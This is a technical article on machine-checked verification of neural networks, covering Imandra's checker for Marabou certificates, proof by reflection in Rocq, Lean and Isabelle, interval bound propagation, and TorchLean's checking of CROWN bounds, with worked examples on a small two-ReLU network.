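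The soundness proof starts at the leaves, with a polynomial form of Farkas' lemma. The lemma applies to a system of equations pᵢ(**x**) = 0 and inequalities qⱼ(**x**) ≥ 0. If some combination of the pᵢ, added to some combination of the qⱼ with non-negative multipliers, is negative for every **x**, then no **x** satisfies the whole system.

The converse is that such a combination exists whenever the list has no solution. Desmartin and colleagues did not need to prove this in Imandra, because it concerns whether a verifier can always find a certificate, not whether an accepted certificate is right. They proved the other direction using two main lemmas, that an accepted certificate always evaluates to a negative number and that a solution always makes it evaluate to zero or more. With its supporting lemmas, the proof is nearly 200 lines long. Rocq already had proofs of Farkas' lemma, but these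 depend heavily on a large matrix library, and the polynomial form suits Imandra's automation better.

A second theorem connects the polynomials to the query, which consists of a matrix and two vectors of bounds. If the polynomial system has no solution, then no **x** satisfies both A**x** = 0 and l ≤ **x** ≤ u. This is easy to see on paper, where a reader can match the example's three equations and twelve inequalities, two for each of its six variables, with the query by eye. Imandra needed little guidance to prove the part about the equations, but the bounds took more work. The code builds each bound polynomial by position, with a single non-zero coefficient, while the function that compares a vector with its bounds goes through the lists one entry at a time, so the team had to prove that the two agree.

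For the inner nodes, the team had to formalise the argument that splitting on a ReLU loses no solutions. Their proof goes through the vector position by position. Where a bound has changed, the phase of the ReLU justifies the new bound, and everywhere else the old bound still applies. The proof assumes that b, f and aux are three different positions.

The published paper misstates the lemma. It gives the active child an *upper* bound of 0 on b, whereas the code and the written proof use a lower bound of 0. As printed, the lemma is false, since x = 0.5 in the example would fit neither child. The mistake doesn't affect the checker, because Imandra's theorem is about the code.

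The proof then combines these results by induction over the tree. The polynomial argument covers the leaves, and the result about splits shows that if the conclusion holds for both children, it holds for their parent. Imandra derived the induction scheme from the recursion in check_tree. The team had to add a proof that the lists still have matching lengths after each split, because the other lemmas rely on it.

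### What the theorem is about

The final theorem has this form:

```
For all A, u, l, C, T and x:
  if    valid_proof(A, u, l, C, T)  and  well_formed_vector(A, x)
  then  unsat(A, u, l, C, x)
```

The first condition, valid_proof, runs check_tree and some structural checks, such as whether the matrix dimensions are consistent. The second requires **x** to have one entry for each column of A. The conclusion is that **x** is not a solution of the query. Since the theorem holds for every **x** of the right length, an accepted tree proves that the query has no solution. In the example, no real values of x, h₁, h₂, aux₁, aux₂ and y satisfy the query with y ≥ 1.5.

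Many of the lemmas require vectors to have equal lengths because the checker stores them as lists, which can differ in length. In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues also tried sparse vectors, which store only some entries and treat the rest as zero, so there are no lengths to compare. They chose lists for the proof because Imandra already had verified functions and properties for lists.

The theorem covers only the query (A, u, l, C), not a network file or the requirement from which somebody built the query. If Marabou wrote a wrong weight into A, the checker could correctly accept a proof about the wrong network. In an October 2025 talk about the checker, Desmartin and colleagues listed the gap between the network and the query as future work.

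The theorem also does not guarantee that the checker will accept valid certificates, since a program that rejected every certificate would satisfy it. Whether the checker is useful in practice has to be tested.

### How long checking takes

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of queries. One concerns a network that predicts whether two vehicles following curved paths at different speeds will collide, and the other a network that steers a robot. They chose these sets because they contain many UNSAT queries that Marabou can solve quickly. Marabou produced no proofs for the queries it settled during preprocessing, and the team left out proofs of 5 MB or more.

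| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| UNSAT proofs produced | 293 | 213 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average solving time in Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average checking time in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average checking time in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs, which is good evidence that the Imandra checker works on real certificates of this size. The experiment found no errors in the C++ checker's results, so the benefit of the new checker here was added assurance.

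The paper reports that checking proofs in Imandra takes 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as Marabou takes to solve a query and check its own proof. Marabou spends nearly all of that time solving, because its C++ checker is so fast. Solving a query and then checking the proof in Imandra therefore takes about 5.6 to 5.7 times as long as the original process. Imandra is roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker alone on the collision-avoidance proofs and 900 times slower on the robot proofs.

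The relevant comparison depends on the use. A team that verifies a network once before deployment may not mind waiting half a minute instead of five seconds. The gap between the two checkers better measures how much time the Imandra version spends on work that a faster program could avoid.

Desmartin and colleagues suggest that Imandra's checking time may be proportional to Marabou's solving time, because the two networks differ in size but gave similar ratios. They say this needs more investigation, and two averages are weak evidence. The 2024 version reported average times of 0.92 seconds for solving, 0.05 seconds for the C++ check and 106 seconds for the Imandra check, which therefore took about 115 times as long as solving. Changes to the checker or the test queries could explain the difference, but the factor of four to five is clearly not a general rule.

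The team attributes the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and lists. Exact numbers can grow longer with each operation, whereas floating-point numbers have a fixed size that the processor handles directly. Reaching the hundredth entry of a list means stepping through the ninety-nine before it. In a row of A, most of the entries stepped through are zeros, because each equation involves only a few variables. The paper doesn't measure the two effects separately.

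The prototype's tests on five queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks give some idea of how much lists slow the checker. When Desmartin and colleagues left the bound-tightening lemmas unchecked, the list version took between 58 and 425 seconds per proof and the sparse version between 11 and 50, both using exact arithmetic. The sparse version was 11 to 18 times faster on four of the proofs but hardly faster on the fifth. When the lemmas were also checked, the sparse version was slower than the list version on all five proofs, and on one it took almost three and a half hours instead of about five minutes. The team suspected inefficient code. A better data structure could therefore make the checker much faster, but switching to the prototype's sparse vectors would not be enough.

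### The lemmas left out of the proof

Marabou derives some bounds from ReLU constraints, such as h₂ ≤ 0 when the input to the second ReLU is at most zero. The team switched off the proofs of these lemmas for the 2025 measurements. The Imandra project includes code for the lemmas, but nobody has proved that code sound, and the version of check_tree covered by the theorem ignores any lemmas in the tree.

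The one-node proof of y < 1.5, for example, relies on the derived bound h₂ ≤ 0. The verified checker would use only the original bound h₂ ≤ 1, compute 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and reject the proof, although the claim is true. Marabou can avoid this by running without the lemmas and splitting instead, which adds one split here. On a larger network the number of splits can grow exponentially, and Desmartin and colleagues regard the lemmas as essential for larger problems.

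Proving that the lemma rules are sound looks feasible, since each is a short fact about max(0, b), but checking the lemmas quickly looks harder. In the 2023 tests, full checking with lists took 311 to 2,210 seconds per proof, about five times as long as checking without the lemmas and 120 to 180 times as long as the C++ checker took.

One way to speed up checking is to check fewer lemmas. Isac and colleagues found that Marabou stores many lemmas that the finished proof never uses. Their method starts from the vector w at a leaf and uses the signs in wᵀA to find which bounds the leaf relies on. If a lemma supplied one of those bounds, the method keeps it and examines its vector in the same way. It can then delete any lemma it hasn't reached. A further step looks for lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need. The best version of the method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average, depending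 on the benchmark, and checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to Marabou's running time.

Certificates can also be made sparser. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that an infeasible linear system in d variables always has a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The active leaf of the example has six variables, so its limit is seven, and its certificate uses six multipliers, three for the equations and three for the bounds. The paper also describes exact checks for bound-tightening steps and for contradictions at leaves.

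Desmartin and colleagues expect that extending the Imandra checker to other piecewise-linear functions, such as max pooling, will be fairly straightforward. Smooth functions such as tanh are harder, because verifiers replace them with approximate bounds and Marabou doesn't yet produce proofs for those bounds. The team also wants to connect the checker to the Vehicle language, which lets users write requirements for a network and translates them into queries. In May 2026, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* still described that connection as future work.

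## Running the decision procedure inside the proof assistant

Desmartin and colleagues proved one theorem that covers every query, but a user who asks about a particular network must still run the checker on a certificate and trust that run. In proof by reflection, the proof assistant itself runs a program while checking a proof, and the user gets an ordinary theorem about that network. The program can be a certificate checker like the one in Imandra, or a procedure that computes a guarantee from the network and the input region alone, without an outside verifier.

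### One proof about a program, then many theorems

Chlipala's textbook chapter *Library Cpdt.Reflection* introduces the method with even numbers. Two rules define "even": 0 is even, and if n is even, then so is n + 2. An ordinary proof that 1,000 is even applies the second rule 500 times. Each application also includes the number it applies to, so the proof grows faster than the number does. A few lines of code can check whether a number is even, but the proof assistant can't accept the result without a proof that the number is even whenever the code answers "yes". This only has to be proved once. After that, running the code is enough for any number.

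The same plan works for networks. The user describes the problem as a piece of data, p, containing the layers with their weights, the input box and a limit c. This step is necessary because a function inside a proof assistant can take data apart, but not a proposition such as "N(x) < 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1". The developers then write a function called check and prove a theorem about it:

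```
p          = (layers, box, c)
meaning p  = for every real x in the box, the network's output is below c
check p    = true or false, computed from p

check_sound:  for all p, if check p = true, then meaning p
```

The weights in `p` are fractions. Proof assistants define the real numbers in ways that suit proofs, but programs generally can't calculate with those definitions. So `check` works on fractions, and `meaning` treats those fractions as real numbers.

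For each new network, the complete proof is

```
check_sound p (refl true)
```

Here refl true, the standard proof that true equals true, serves as the proof that check p equals true. This works because the kernels of Rocq and Lean treat two expressions as interchangeable if they compute to the same value. The kernel runs check p, accepts the proof if the result is true, and rejects it if the result is false.

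The proof contains the data in `p` and a fixed wrapper around it. It doesn't record the multiplications or comparisons, so it has the same length whether `check` runs for a second or an hour. An ordinary proof about a network with a million weights would need at least one step for each multiplication. The shorter proof saves storage, but anyone who rechecks it has to run the whole computation again.

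Boutin (1997), in *Using reflection to build efficient and certified decision procedures*, set out this approach for Rocq. The procedure has to be a program that the proof assistant's logic can express. In practice, as Claret, González Huesca and colleagues point out in *Lightweight proof by reflection using a posteriori simulation of effectful computation*, the program must be purely functional and always terminate. They also describe an alternative, in which the search is written in an ordinary, faster language and a certified checker examines its output. Marabou and the Imandra checker divide the work this way. The theorem about the Imandra checker already has the form of check_sound, with the proof tree as part of the data, so a port to Rocq or Lean could run inside the kernel and produce a theorem for each accepted certificate.

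### Interval bound propagation

A simple choice for check is interval bound propagation, the range tracking that earlier gave an upper bound of 2 for the example network. It sends a box through the network instead of a point. Suppose that each input xⱼ of an affine layer lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. The bounds on output zᵢ are

```
lower zᵢ = bᵢ + (sum of Wᵢⱼ·lⱼ over all Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0) + (sum of Wᵢⱼ·uⱼ over all Wᵢⱼ < 0)
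upper zᵢ = bᵢ + (sum of Wᵢⱼ·uⱼ over all Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0) + (sum of Wᵢⱼ·lⱼ over all Wᵢⱼ < 0)
```

A negative weight swaps the two bounds, because the output is then largest when the input is smallest. For a ReLU, the rule turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. At the end, `check` returns true if the upper bound on the output is less than c.

On the example network, the rules give these intervals:

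| x | −x | h₁ = ReLU(x) | h₂ = ReLU(−x) | y = h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |

On the whole interval, check can't prove y < 1.5, since 2 is not below 1.5. On each half it can.

The soundness proof uses one lemma for each kind of layer. For an affine layer, the argument is the same as for M in Marabou's certificates. The sign of each weight determines which end of an input's range gives the larger product, and adding the products and the bias gives the two bounds above. For ReLU, max(0, z) never falls as z rises, so l ≤ z ≤ u implies max(0, l) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ max(0, u).

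Induction over the list of layers then extends this to the whole network. The claim is that for every box and every point in it, the network's output lies in the box that the procedure returns. With no layers, the point and the box are unchanged, so the claim holds. Otherwise, the lemma for the first layer shows that the layer's output lies in the new box, and the induction hypothesis, applied to that output and box, covers the remaining layers. The claim has to be about every box because a hypothesis about the original input box alone would not apply from the second layer onwards.

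To combine the two halves of the example, the developers need the additional fact that every real number is at most 0 or at least 0. They can also build the splitting into `check`. The proof is then still `check_sound p (refl true)`, however many pieces the procedure examines.

Where the procedure splits the interval affects only whether the proof succeeds. If it splits at 0.5, the piece from −1 to 0.5 gets an upper bound of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which narrowly fails the test. Splitting that piece again at −0.25 gives bounds of 1 and 0.75, and the proof succeeds. An untrusted program can therefore supply the splits, because a bad split can make `check` return false but can't make it wrongly return true.

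Exact arithmetic makes the numbers longer as they pass through the network. A 32-bit floating-point weight has up to 24 significant binary digits, so the product of two such numbers can have 48, and every further layer adds more. The procedure can shorten them by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. This makes the boxes slightly larger, and the only addition to the soundness proof is the fact that a point in a box is also in any larger box around it.

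### How far splitting can go

Interval bound propagation takes little computation, but it doesn't track how the values in a layer depend on one another, and the resulting error can grow with depth. For example, applying a layer that maps (a, b) to (a + b, a − b) twice gives (2a, 2b). If a and b start between −1 and 1, both results lie between −2 and 2, but the interval rules give −2 to 2 after the first layer and −4 to 4 after the second. Each further pair of such layers doubles the ratio of the computed range to the true one.

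Splitting reduces the error. Brucker and Stell's *Interval Analysis* (2024), a library for Isabelle/HOL, includes a formal proof that the computed bounds converge to the true range as the pieces shrink. The proof assumes that the function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and that a smaller input box never produces a larger output box. In the example, a piece [a, b] with 0 inside it gets an upper bound of b − a, while the true maximum is the larger of b and −a. The excess is the smaller of these two numbers, so it is at most half the width of the piece.

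If the true maximum is strictly below c, enough splitting will therefore prove the claim. This guarantee is useful for a network with only a few inputs, but for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, halving the range of every pixel once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

### Why "false" proves nothing

For the region from −1 to 1, check returns false for both the true claim y < 1.5 and the false claim y < 0.9. This is consistent with check_sound, which applies only when check returns true. To conclude anything from a result of false, the developers would have to prove a second theorem, that check p = false implies the claim is wrong. That theorem does not hold for interval bound propagation, because y < 1.5 is a counterexample.

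Both theorems hold for a procedure that goes through every combination of ReLU phases and solves the linear constraints exactly in each, but the number of combinations may double with every ReLU. Showing that a claim is false takes less computation with a counterexample, which can also be checked inside the proof assistant. For example, evaluating N at x = 0.95 there proves that y < 0.9 fails.

### What runs the function, and what that adds to the trusted base

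The kernel accepts refl true only if check p evaluates to true. Each proof assistant offers more than one way to evaluate check p, and the faster ones rely on more code that could be wrong.

| Method | How it evaluates check p | Trusted in addition to the basic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq, ordinary reduction | The kernel rewrites the expression step by step | Nothing |
| Rocq, vm_compute | The kernel compiles the expression to bytecode and runs it on a virtual machine | The bytecode compiler and virtual machine |
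| Rocq, native_compute | Rocq produces OCaml code and compiles it to machine code | The translation and the OCaml compiler |
| Isabelle, simplifier | Isabelle rewrites the expression with equations it has proved | Nothing |
| Isabelle, normalization | Isabelle evaluates the expression in ML and translates the result back | The translation in both directions and the ML system |
| Isabelle, eval | Isabelle generates an ML program and runs it | The code generator, its settings and the ML system |
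| Lean, decide | The kernel evaluates the expression | Nothing |
| Lean, native_decide | Lean compiles the expression to machine code and runs it | The Lean compiler and any replacement code |

In Rocq, the evaluators behind vm_compute and native_compute are far more complicated than step-by-step rewriting, and they have had soundness bugs. Older versions of the virtual machine mishandled data types with more than 255 constructors, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. That bug has been fixed, but the developers' public list of critical bugs includes others in both evaluators. Rocq's Print Assumptions command lists the axioms a theorem depends on but not whether its proof used vm_compute, so anyone who wants to rule that out has to inspect the proof itself.

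Isabelle's kernel has no rule that lets it run a program and accept the result, so the simplifier has to justify each rewriting step through the kernel. The proof is therefore as long as the computation, although Isabelle normally discards the steps once it has checked them. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) contrasts this step-by-step style with reflection. The normalization and eval methods avoid these rewriting steps by accepting a result from outside the kernel. Isabelle records which theorems depend on such results, and the thm_oracles command shows them.

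The settings of Isabelle's code generator matter because users can tell it to replace a mathematical type with a type from the target language. The standard library theory Code_Real_Approx_By_Float, for example, replaces real numbers with floating-point numbers. It contains a warning that this is inconsistent and demonstrates the problem with a proof of False. Mathematically, cos(π/2) is 0, but the floating-point calculation gives a tiny non-zero number, so eval "proves" that it isn't 0. Someone verifying a network might well want to use such a setting because it would make the arithmetic much faster.

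Lean's `decide` evaluates the expression twice by default, first in the part of Lean that builds proofs and then in the kernel. The option `decide +kernel` skips the first evaluation. Either evaluation can get stuck on recursive functions that Lean accepted only because of a separate proof of termination, since evaluating them means evaluating that proof too. Developers therefore have to write a reflective procedure in a form that the kernel can run.

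Native evaluation avoids most of these limits, but The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that it can produce invalid proofs whenever the compiled code and the kernel would disagree. This can happen without a bug in the compiler, because Lean lets developers attach a faster replacement to a definition, and only the compiled program uses it. Suppose a developer writes a fast version of interval bound propagation and forgets to swap the bounds for negative weights. On the region from −1 to 0.5, this version would compute −0.5 as the upper bound of −x, then 0 for h₂ and 0.5 for y. With native_decide, Lean would accept a theorem that N(x) < 0.9 on this region, although N(−1) = 1. The soundness proof would remain valid, because it concerns the original definition.

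Carneiro (2025) objects in *ofReduceBool and all that* that relying on native_decide means trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". Moreira-Rosa (2025) notes in *About native_decide* that Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, doesn't allow it. Lean's reference manual is more favourable to specific, well-reviewed uses and gives the example of bv_decide, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers. An outside solver produces a certificate and compiled Lean code checks it, so the user has to trust the checking code and the compiler but not the solver. A neural network checker could work the same way.

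Lean changed how it records native evaluation in 2026. Up to version 4.28, the kernel called the compiled code, and the list of a theorem's axioms included a general entry, Lean.trustCompiler. Independent proof checkers could not check such proofs because they had no access to the compiler. Since version 4.29, the tactic runs the code itself and, if the result is true, adds an axiom stating that this particular computation gives true. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the list of axioms has a separate entry for each computation, with a link to the place in the proof that produced it. For the example, two native runs, one for each half of the interval, would add two axioms. An independent checker should now be able to check everything else in the proof, but it still has to accept these two axioms without checking them.

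### Networks in Isabelle/HOL

*Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* (Brucker and Stell, 2023) showed how to represent trained networks in a proof assistant, using the example of a network that recognises digits on a dot-matrix display. The current, larger version of their library, described in *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026), defines feed-forward networks both as graphs of neurons and as sequences of layers. The layers have a list-based version, which suits running and verifying a particular network, and a matrix-based version, which suits general theorems. The library includes proofs that these two versions compute the same outputs.

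A user trains a network in TensorFlow and exports it in the TensorFlow.js format, which consists of a text file describing the layers and a binary file containing the weights. A single Isabelle command reads both files, writes the network as a set of definitions, and proves some basic facts, such as that the sizes of neighbouring layers match. The code that reads the files is part of the trusted base. To catch mistakes in it, the user can import test inputs along with TensorFlow's predictions and compare those predictions with the Isabelle network's outputs. The comparison needs a small tolerance because TensorFlow rounds, while Isabelle calculates with exact real numbers. The import also rounds the weights slightly. For example, one weight appears in Isabelle as 0.6684626, which no binary floating-point number can represent exactly.

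A setting determines how the import proves its basic facts. The default is normalization, but the user can choose eval, which is often much faster, or a "safe" mode that avoids generated code. Two other modes skip the proofs or assert the facts without proof. Brucker and Stell use eval for the imports in their examples, so any theorem that uses the imported facts also relies on the code generator.

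The examples are very small. One network, with 9 inputs, 3 hidden neurons and 4 outputs, classifies 3-by-3-pixel pictures as one of four compass directions. All its activation functions are linear, so it amounts to a single affine map. Isabelle uses eval to prove the theorems about its classifications of four pictures. Each theorem covers only one picture, so it amounts to a formally recorded test run.

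The other example has stronger theorems. Its network has 4 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, and it decides whether a picture of 2 by 2 pixels contains a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. The hidden neurons use a step function, which is 0 for inputs up to zero and 1 above. For the list version, Isabelle's simplifier unfolds the network into an explicit formula. The answer turns out to depend only on one weighted sum of the pixels,

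s = 2(x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀).

The network classifies the input as one kind of line if s is above 5 and at most 7, or above 23 and at most 25. It classifies the input as the other kind if s is above 9 and at most 11, or above 19 and at most 21. For every other value, it classifies the input as having no line. The network therefore assigns exactly one class to any four real numbers, and Brucker and Stell prove this as a theorem.

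They also prove robustness for regions around the four ideal lines. For example, if x₃ and x₂ are between 0.96 and 1 (nearly black) and the other two pixels are between 0 and 0.04 (nearly white), the network always recognises the line. In this region s runs from 5.76 to 6.96, just under the limit of 7. The tolerance could hardly be larger, because with x₃ = x₂ = 1 and the other two pixels at 0.05, s is 7.2 and the network reports no line, though a person would still see one.

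For the line formed by x₃ and x₁, the theorem allows a deviation of 0.05. The largest value of s is then exactly 11, the last value at which the network gives the right answer. The proof succeeds because the arithmetic is exact. A procedure that rounded 0.05 up to a binary fraction would get a bound slightly above 11 and would have to return "false".

This closed-form method is not reflection in the strict sense, because it has no check function with a soundness theorem. The simplifier derives a new formula for each network, and on larger networks the formula could become enormous. Sixteen step functions can have up to 2¹⁶ combinations of outputs. Here all the step functions depend on the same sum s, and only eight thresholds remain, but a typical trained network lacks this structure.

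Stell's doctoral thesis at the University of Exeter, *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems* (2025), adds interval analysis, which scales better, and a refinement that subdivides the input. The method's soundness rests on two general properties that Stell proved for network computations. Inclusion isotonicity means that if one input box lies inside another, its output box lies inside the other's output box. The interval extension property means that a box containing only the point x gives exactly the output N(x). Since this single-point box lies inside any box that contains x, N(x) lies inside that box's output. This establishes soundness without a separate induction for each claim.

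A Rocq formalisation contains a verified program that takes a similar closed-form approach, converting a network with piecewise affine activations, such as ReLU, into a single piecewise affine function. For the example network, this function is −x for x ≤ 0 and x for x ≥ 0. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) implements interval bound propagation in Lean for a wider range of networks, and can also check bounds that outside programs compute.

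## Checking bounds computed outside: TorchLean

Interval bound propagation is fast, but it doesn't account for how the values in a layer depend on one another. Marabou's linear constraints do, but solving them is slow. Many of the fastest verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, use CROWN, which is between the two in speed and precision. It bounds every value in the network from above and below by linear functions of the input. TorchLean, the Lean framework that George and colleagues published in February 2026 and have since revised, can compute such bounds itself or check bounds from an outside verifier.

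### Replacing a bend with two lines

Let s be the input to a ReLU, and suppose the verifier already knows that s lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns s everywhere in this range, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. Both cases are already linear. When l < 0 < u, the ReLU is "unstable", and CROWN bounds it with two lines:

```
upper:  ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)
lower:  ReLU(s) ≥ αs,  for any α from 0 to 1
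```

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph is flat and then rises, so it never goes above this line. The lower line is valid because αs is at most s when s is positive and at most 0 when s is negative.

In the example network, the inputs to the two ReLUs are x and −x, and both range from −1 to 1. The upper lines are therefore

```
h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2
h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2
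```

Adding the upper lines gives y ≤ 1 because the terms in x cancel, which proves y < 1.5 without a split. Marabou needed a split or a lemma because its linear constraints allowed the false solution x = 0, h₁ = h₂ = 0.75. The upper lines rule this out because they require h₁ and h₂ to be at most 0.5 at x = 0.

The lower lines give y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x. If the two slopes are equal, this becomes y ≥ 0, and 0 is the true minimum. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the bound is only y ≥ x, which allows values down to −1. The best slopes depend on the claim and on the rest of the network, so a version called α-CROWN searches for them by gradient ascent. A poor choice makes the bound weaker but never false, so nobody has to trust the search.

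For a linear layer, CROWN uses the same sign rule as interval propagation, but applies it to functions instead of numbers. To bound an output from above, it uses the upper bounding function of each input with a positive weight and the lower bounding function of each input with a negative weight. The final bound is a linear function of the network's inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute.

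Many verifiers start from the quantity in the claim and work backwards. TorchLean's *Verification*, a chapter of the project's guide, shows why with two class scores, x and x − 0.1, where x is between 0 and 1. The first score is always higher by 0.1. Bounding each score separately gives the intervals [0, 1] and [−0.1, 0.9], which only prove that the margin is at least −0.9. Bounding the difference directly cancels x and gives exactly 0.1.

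### One graph for running and proving

A TorchLean user defines a network much as in PyTorch, and TorchLean translates it into a graph. Each node has an operation, the earlier nodes it uses, and the shape of its output. The example needs four nodes: the input x, a linear layer that produces (x, −x), a ReLU, and a linear layer that adds the results. Shapes are part of Lean's types, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together.

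TorchLean runs this graph, computes its gradients and bounds its outputs, and the theorems are about the same graph. It can interpret the numbers in several ways:

| Interpretation | Main use |
|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | Theorems |
| Intervals and linear functions | Bounds over a region |
| A bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating point | Running the network with precisely defined rounding |
| Real arithmetic with rounding after each step | Proofs about rounding error |
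| Lean's built-in floating-point numbers | Fast runs |

George and colleagues proved that the two rounding models agree on basic arithmetic as long as no result overflows or is undefined. No such proof exists for the built-in numbers, because their operations are implemented in external code that Lean's kernel can't examine.

TorchLean also proves that backpropagation computes the true derivative of a whole graph if every operation in the graph has a correct derivative rule. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so the result covers it only at other inputs. The result is useful when a requirement involves derivatives, as when a controller must keep reducing some measure of a system's distance from rest.

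### What Lean recomputes

An outside program can do the search and write its results to a file for Lean to check. The guide describes five kinds of data in the file: which node is the input, an interval for each node, a lower and an upper function for each node, the slopes α and, optionally, a phase for each ReLU. For the example, with both slopes set to 0, the bounds would be:

| Value | Interval | Lower function | Upper function |
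|---|---|---|---|
| x | [−1, 1] | x | x |
| −x | [−1, 1] | −x | −x |
| h₁ | [0, 1] | 0 | (x + 1)/2 |
| h₂ | [0, 1] | 0 | (1 − x)/2 |
| y | [0, 2] | 0 | 1 |

The checker goes through the nodes in order. At each one, it confirms that the shapes match the graph and that it has already checked the nodes this one depends on. It then applies its own CROWN rule to those earlier nodes' bounds and the network's weights, and compares the result with the bounds in the file. If the file gave 0.8 as the upper bound on y, the checker would compute 1 and reject it. After the last node, it checks that the bounds imply the claim, which here means 1 < 1.5.

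Lean recomputes the linear bounds, so the copies in the file are useful mainly for finding where the two programs' results differ. The α values are more valuable because the outside program may have needed a long search to find them, while Lean only has to check that each one lies between 0 and 1.

If each node's bounds agree with the rule applied to the bounds of the nodes before it, the soundness theorem guarantees that every node's true value lies within its bounds for every input in the box. The proof has the same structure as the one for interval propagation. TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* states the theorem for any bounding rule, so it applies to plain CROWN and its variants once somebody has proved their rules sound.

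The guide's list of operations with a complete proof for interval bounds includes linear layers, ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and elementwise arithmetic, but not convolution, pooling or softmax. Lean can compute bounds for some networks that use unlisted operations, but the theorem doesn't cover them, and the guide warns that some of the rules for other functions are unsound heuristics. The proof therefore doesn't cover average pooling, which caused the false proofs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

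Lean may also accept a file whose bounds don't quite meet the theorem's requirements, because it compares numbers within a tolerance. It allows this tolerance because writing a floating-point number as decimal text can change it slightly. For example, a file that gives 0.9999999 as the upper bound on y might pass even though y reaches 1. This could affect only claims with almost no margin. Drawing the conclusion from Lean's own bounds avoids the problem.

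A larger gap is that the theorem concerns real numbers, while the checker often runs as a compiled program using floating-point numbers. *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, TorchLean's current overview, warns that acceptance by the compiled checker is not yet a Lean proof. A proof also needs the soundness theorem, its assumptions, and kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted. Running the checker on exact fractions inside the kernel, as in proof by reflection, could supply that evidence, but it would be much slower.

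### The experiments

George and colleagues tested 30 instances from MNIST-FC, a competition benchmark of fully connected networks that recognise handwritten digits. They don't give the networks' sizes, and the times they report appear to be totals for all 30 instances.

| Program | Method | Claims proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with imported α | 6 | 14.21 s |
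| Outside verifier, ordinary processor | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 s |
| Outside verifier, A100 graphics card | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 s |

With imported slopes, Lean took less than twice as long as the outside verifier on an ordinary processor. This slowdown is far smaller than Imandra's, but Imandra used exact arithmetic, while the Lean runs used built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers. The six proofs therefore depend on compiled code and on rounding that nobody has proved harmless, although the paper calls these results "Lean-verified".

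The imported slopes cut Lean's time by more than a third but didn't help it prove any more claims. One likely reason is that Lean draws the lines for each ReLU from interval bounds, which can be much too wide. Suppose the example network had another layer that computed ReLU(y − 1.2). Its true output is always 0, because y never exceeds 1. But the interval bound is only y ≤ 2, so the verifier treats the ReLU as unstable and gives it the upper line 0.4y, which can be as high as 0.4. No choice of α changes that line. If the verifier used the CROWN bound y ≤ 1 instead, the ReLU's input would be at most −0.2 and its output would be exactly 0. George and colleagues likewise conclude that certificates probably need tighter bounds inside the network, or splits, to prove more claims.

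The other classification test is much easier. The network maps the 64 pixels of a small digit image to 10 scores with no hidden layer, so it has no ReLUs and doesn't test the CROWN lines. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 as robust for ε = 0.02, taking 0.032 milliseconds per image on average. Some of the images it couldn't certify may also be robust, because the check bounds each score separately and can fail to prove a margin that holds, as in the two-score example.

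A third experiment, a search for states in which a controller violates a stability condition, shows how slow the bit-by-bit floating-point model is. With a width of 100, ten candidate states and one search step, PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. The search does not prove that the controller is stable.

### Can Lean check a proof that uses splits?

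When α,β-CROWN splits a problem, its β part adds adjustable multipliers that carry the split's condition, such as "this ReLU is active", into the bounds. In TorchLean's files, β is instead a label that marks each ReLU as inactive (−1), undecided (0) or active (1). Lean accepts "active" only if the ReLU's input interval has l ≥ 0, and "inactive" only if it has u ≤ 0. Without this test, a file could label both ReLUs in the example inactive on the whole interval, which would give y = 0 and a "proof" of the false claim y < 0.9.

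The test keeps the labels safe but limits their value. If the interval already settles a ReLU's phase, CROWN treats that ReLU exactly even without a label. The labels therefore help only if the split has narrowed the intervals. Splitting the input region narrows them. On the half from −1 to 0, the first ReLU is inactive, the second is active, and y is exactly −x. But a split on a ReLU deep inside a network usually leaves a set of inputs that isn't a box. Interval propagation from the original input box then can't justify the narrower interval, so the certificate would need another proof of it.

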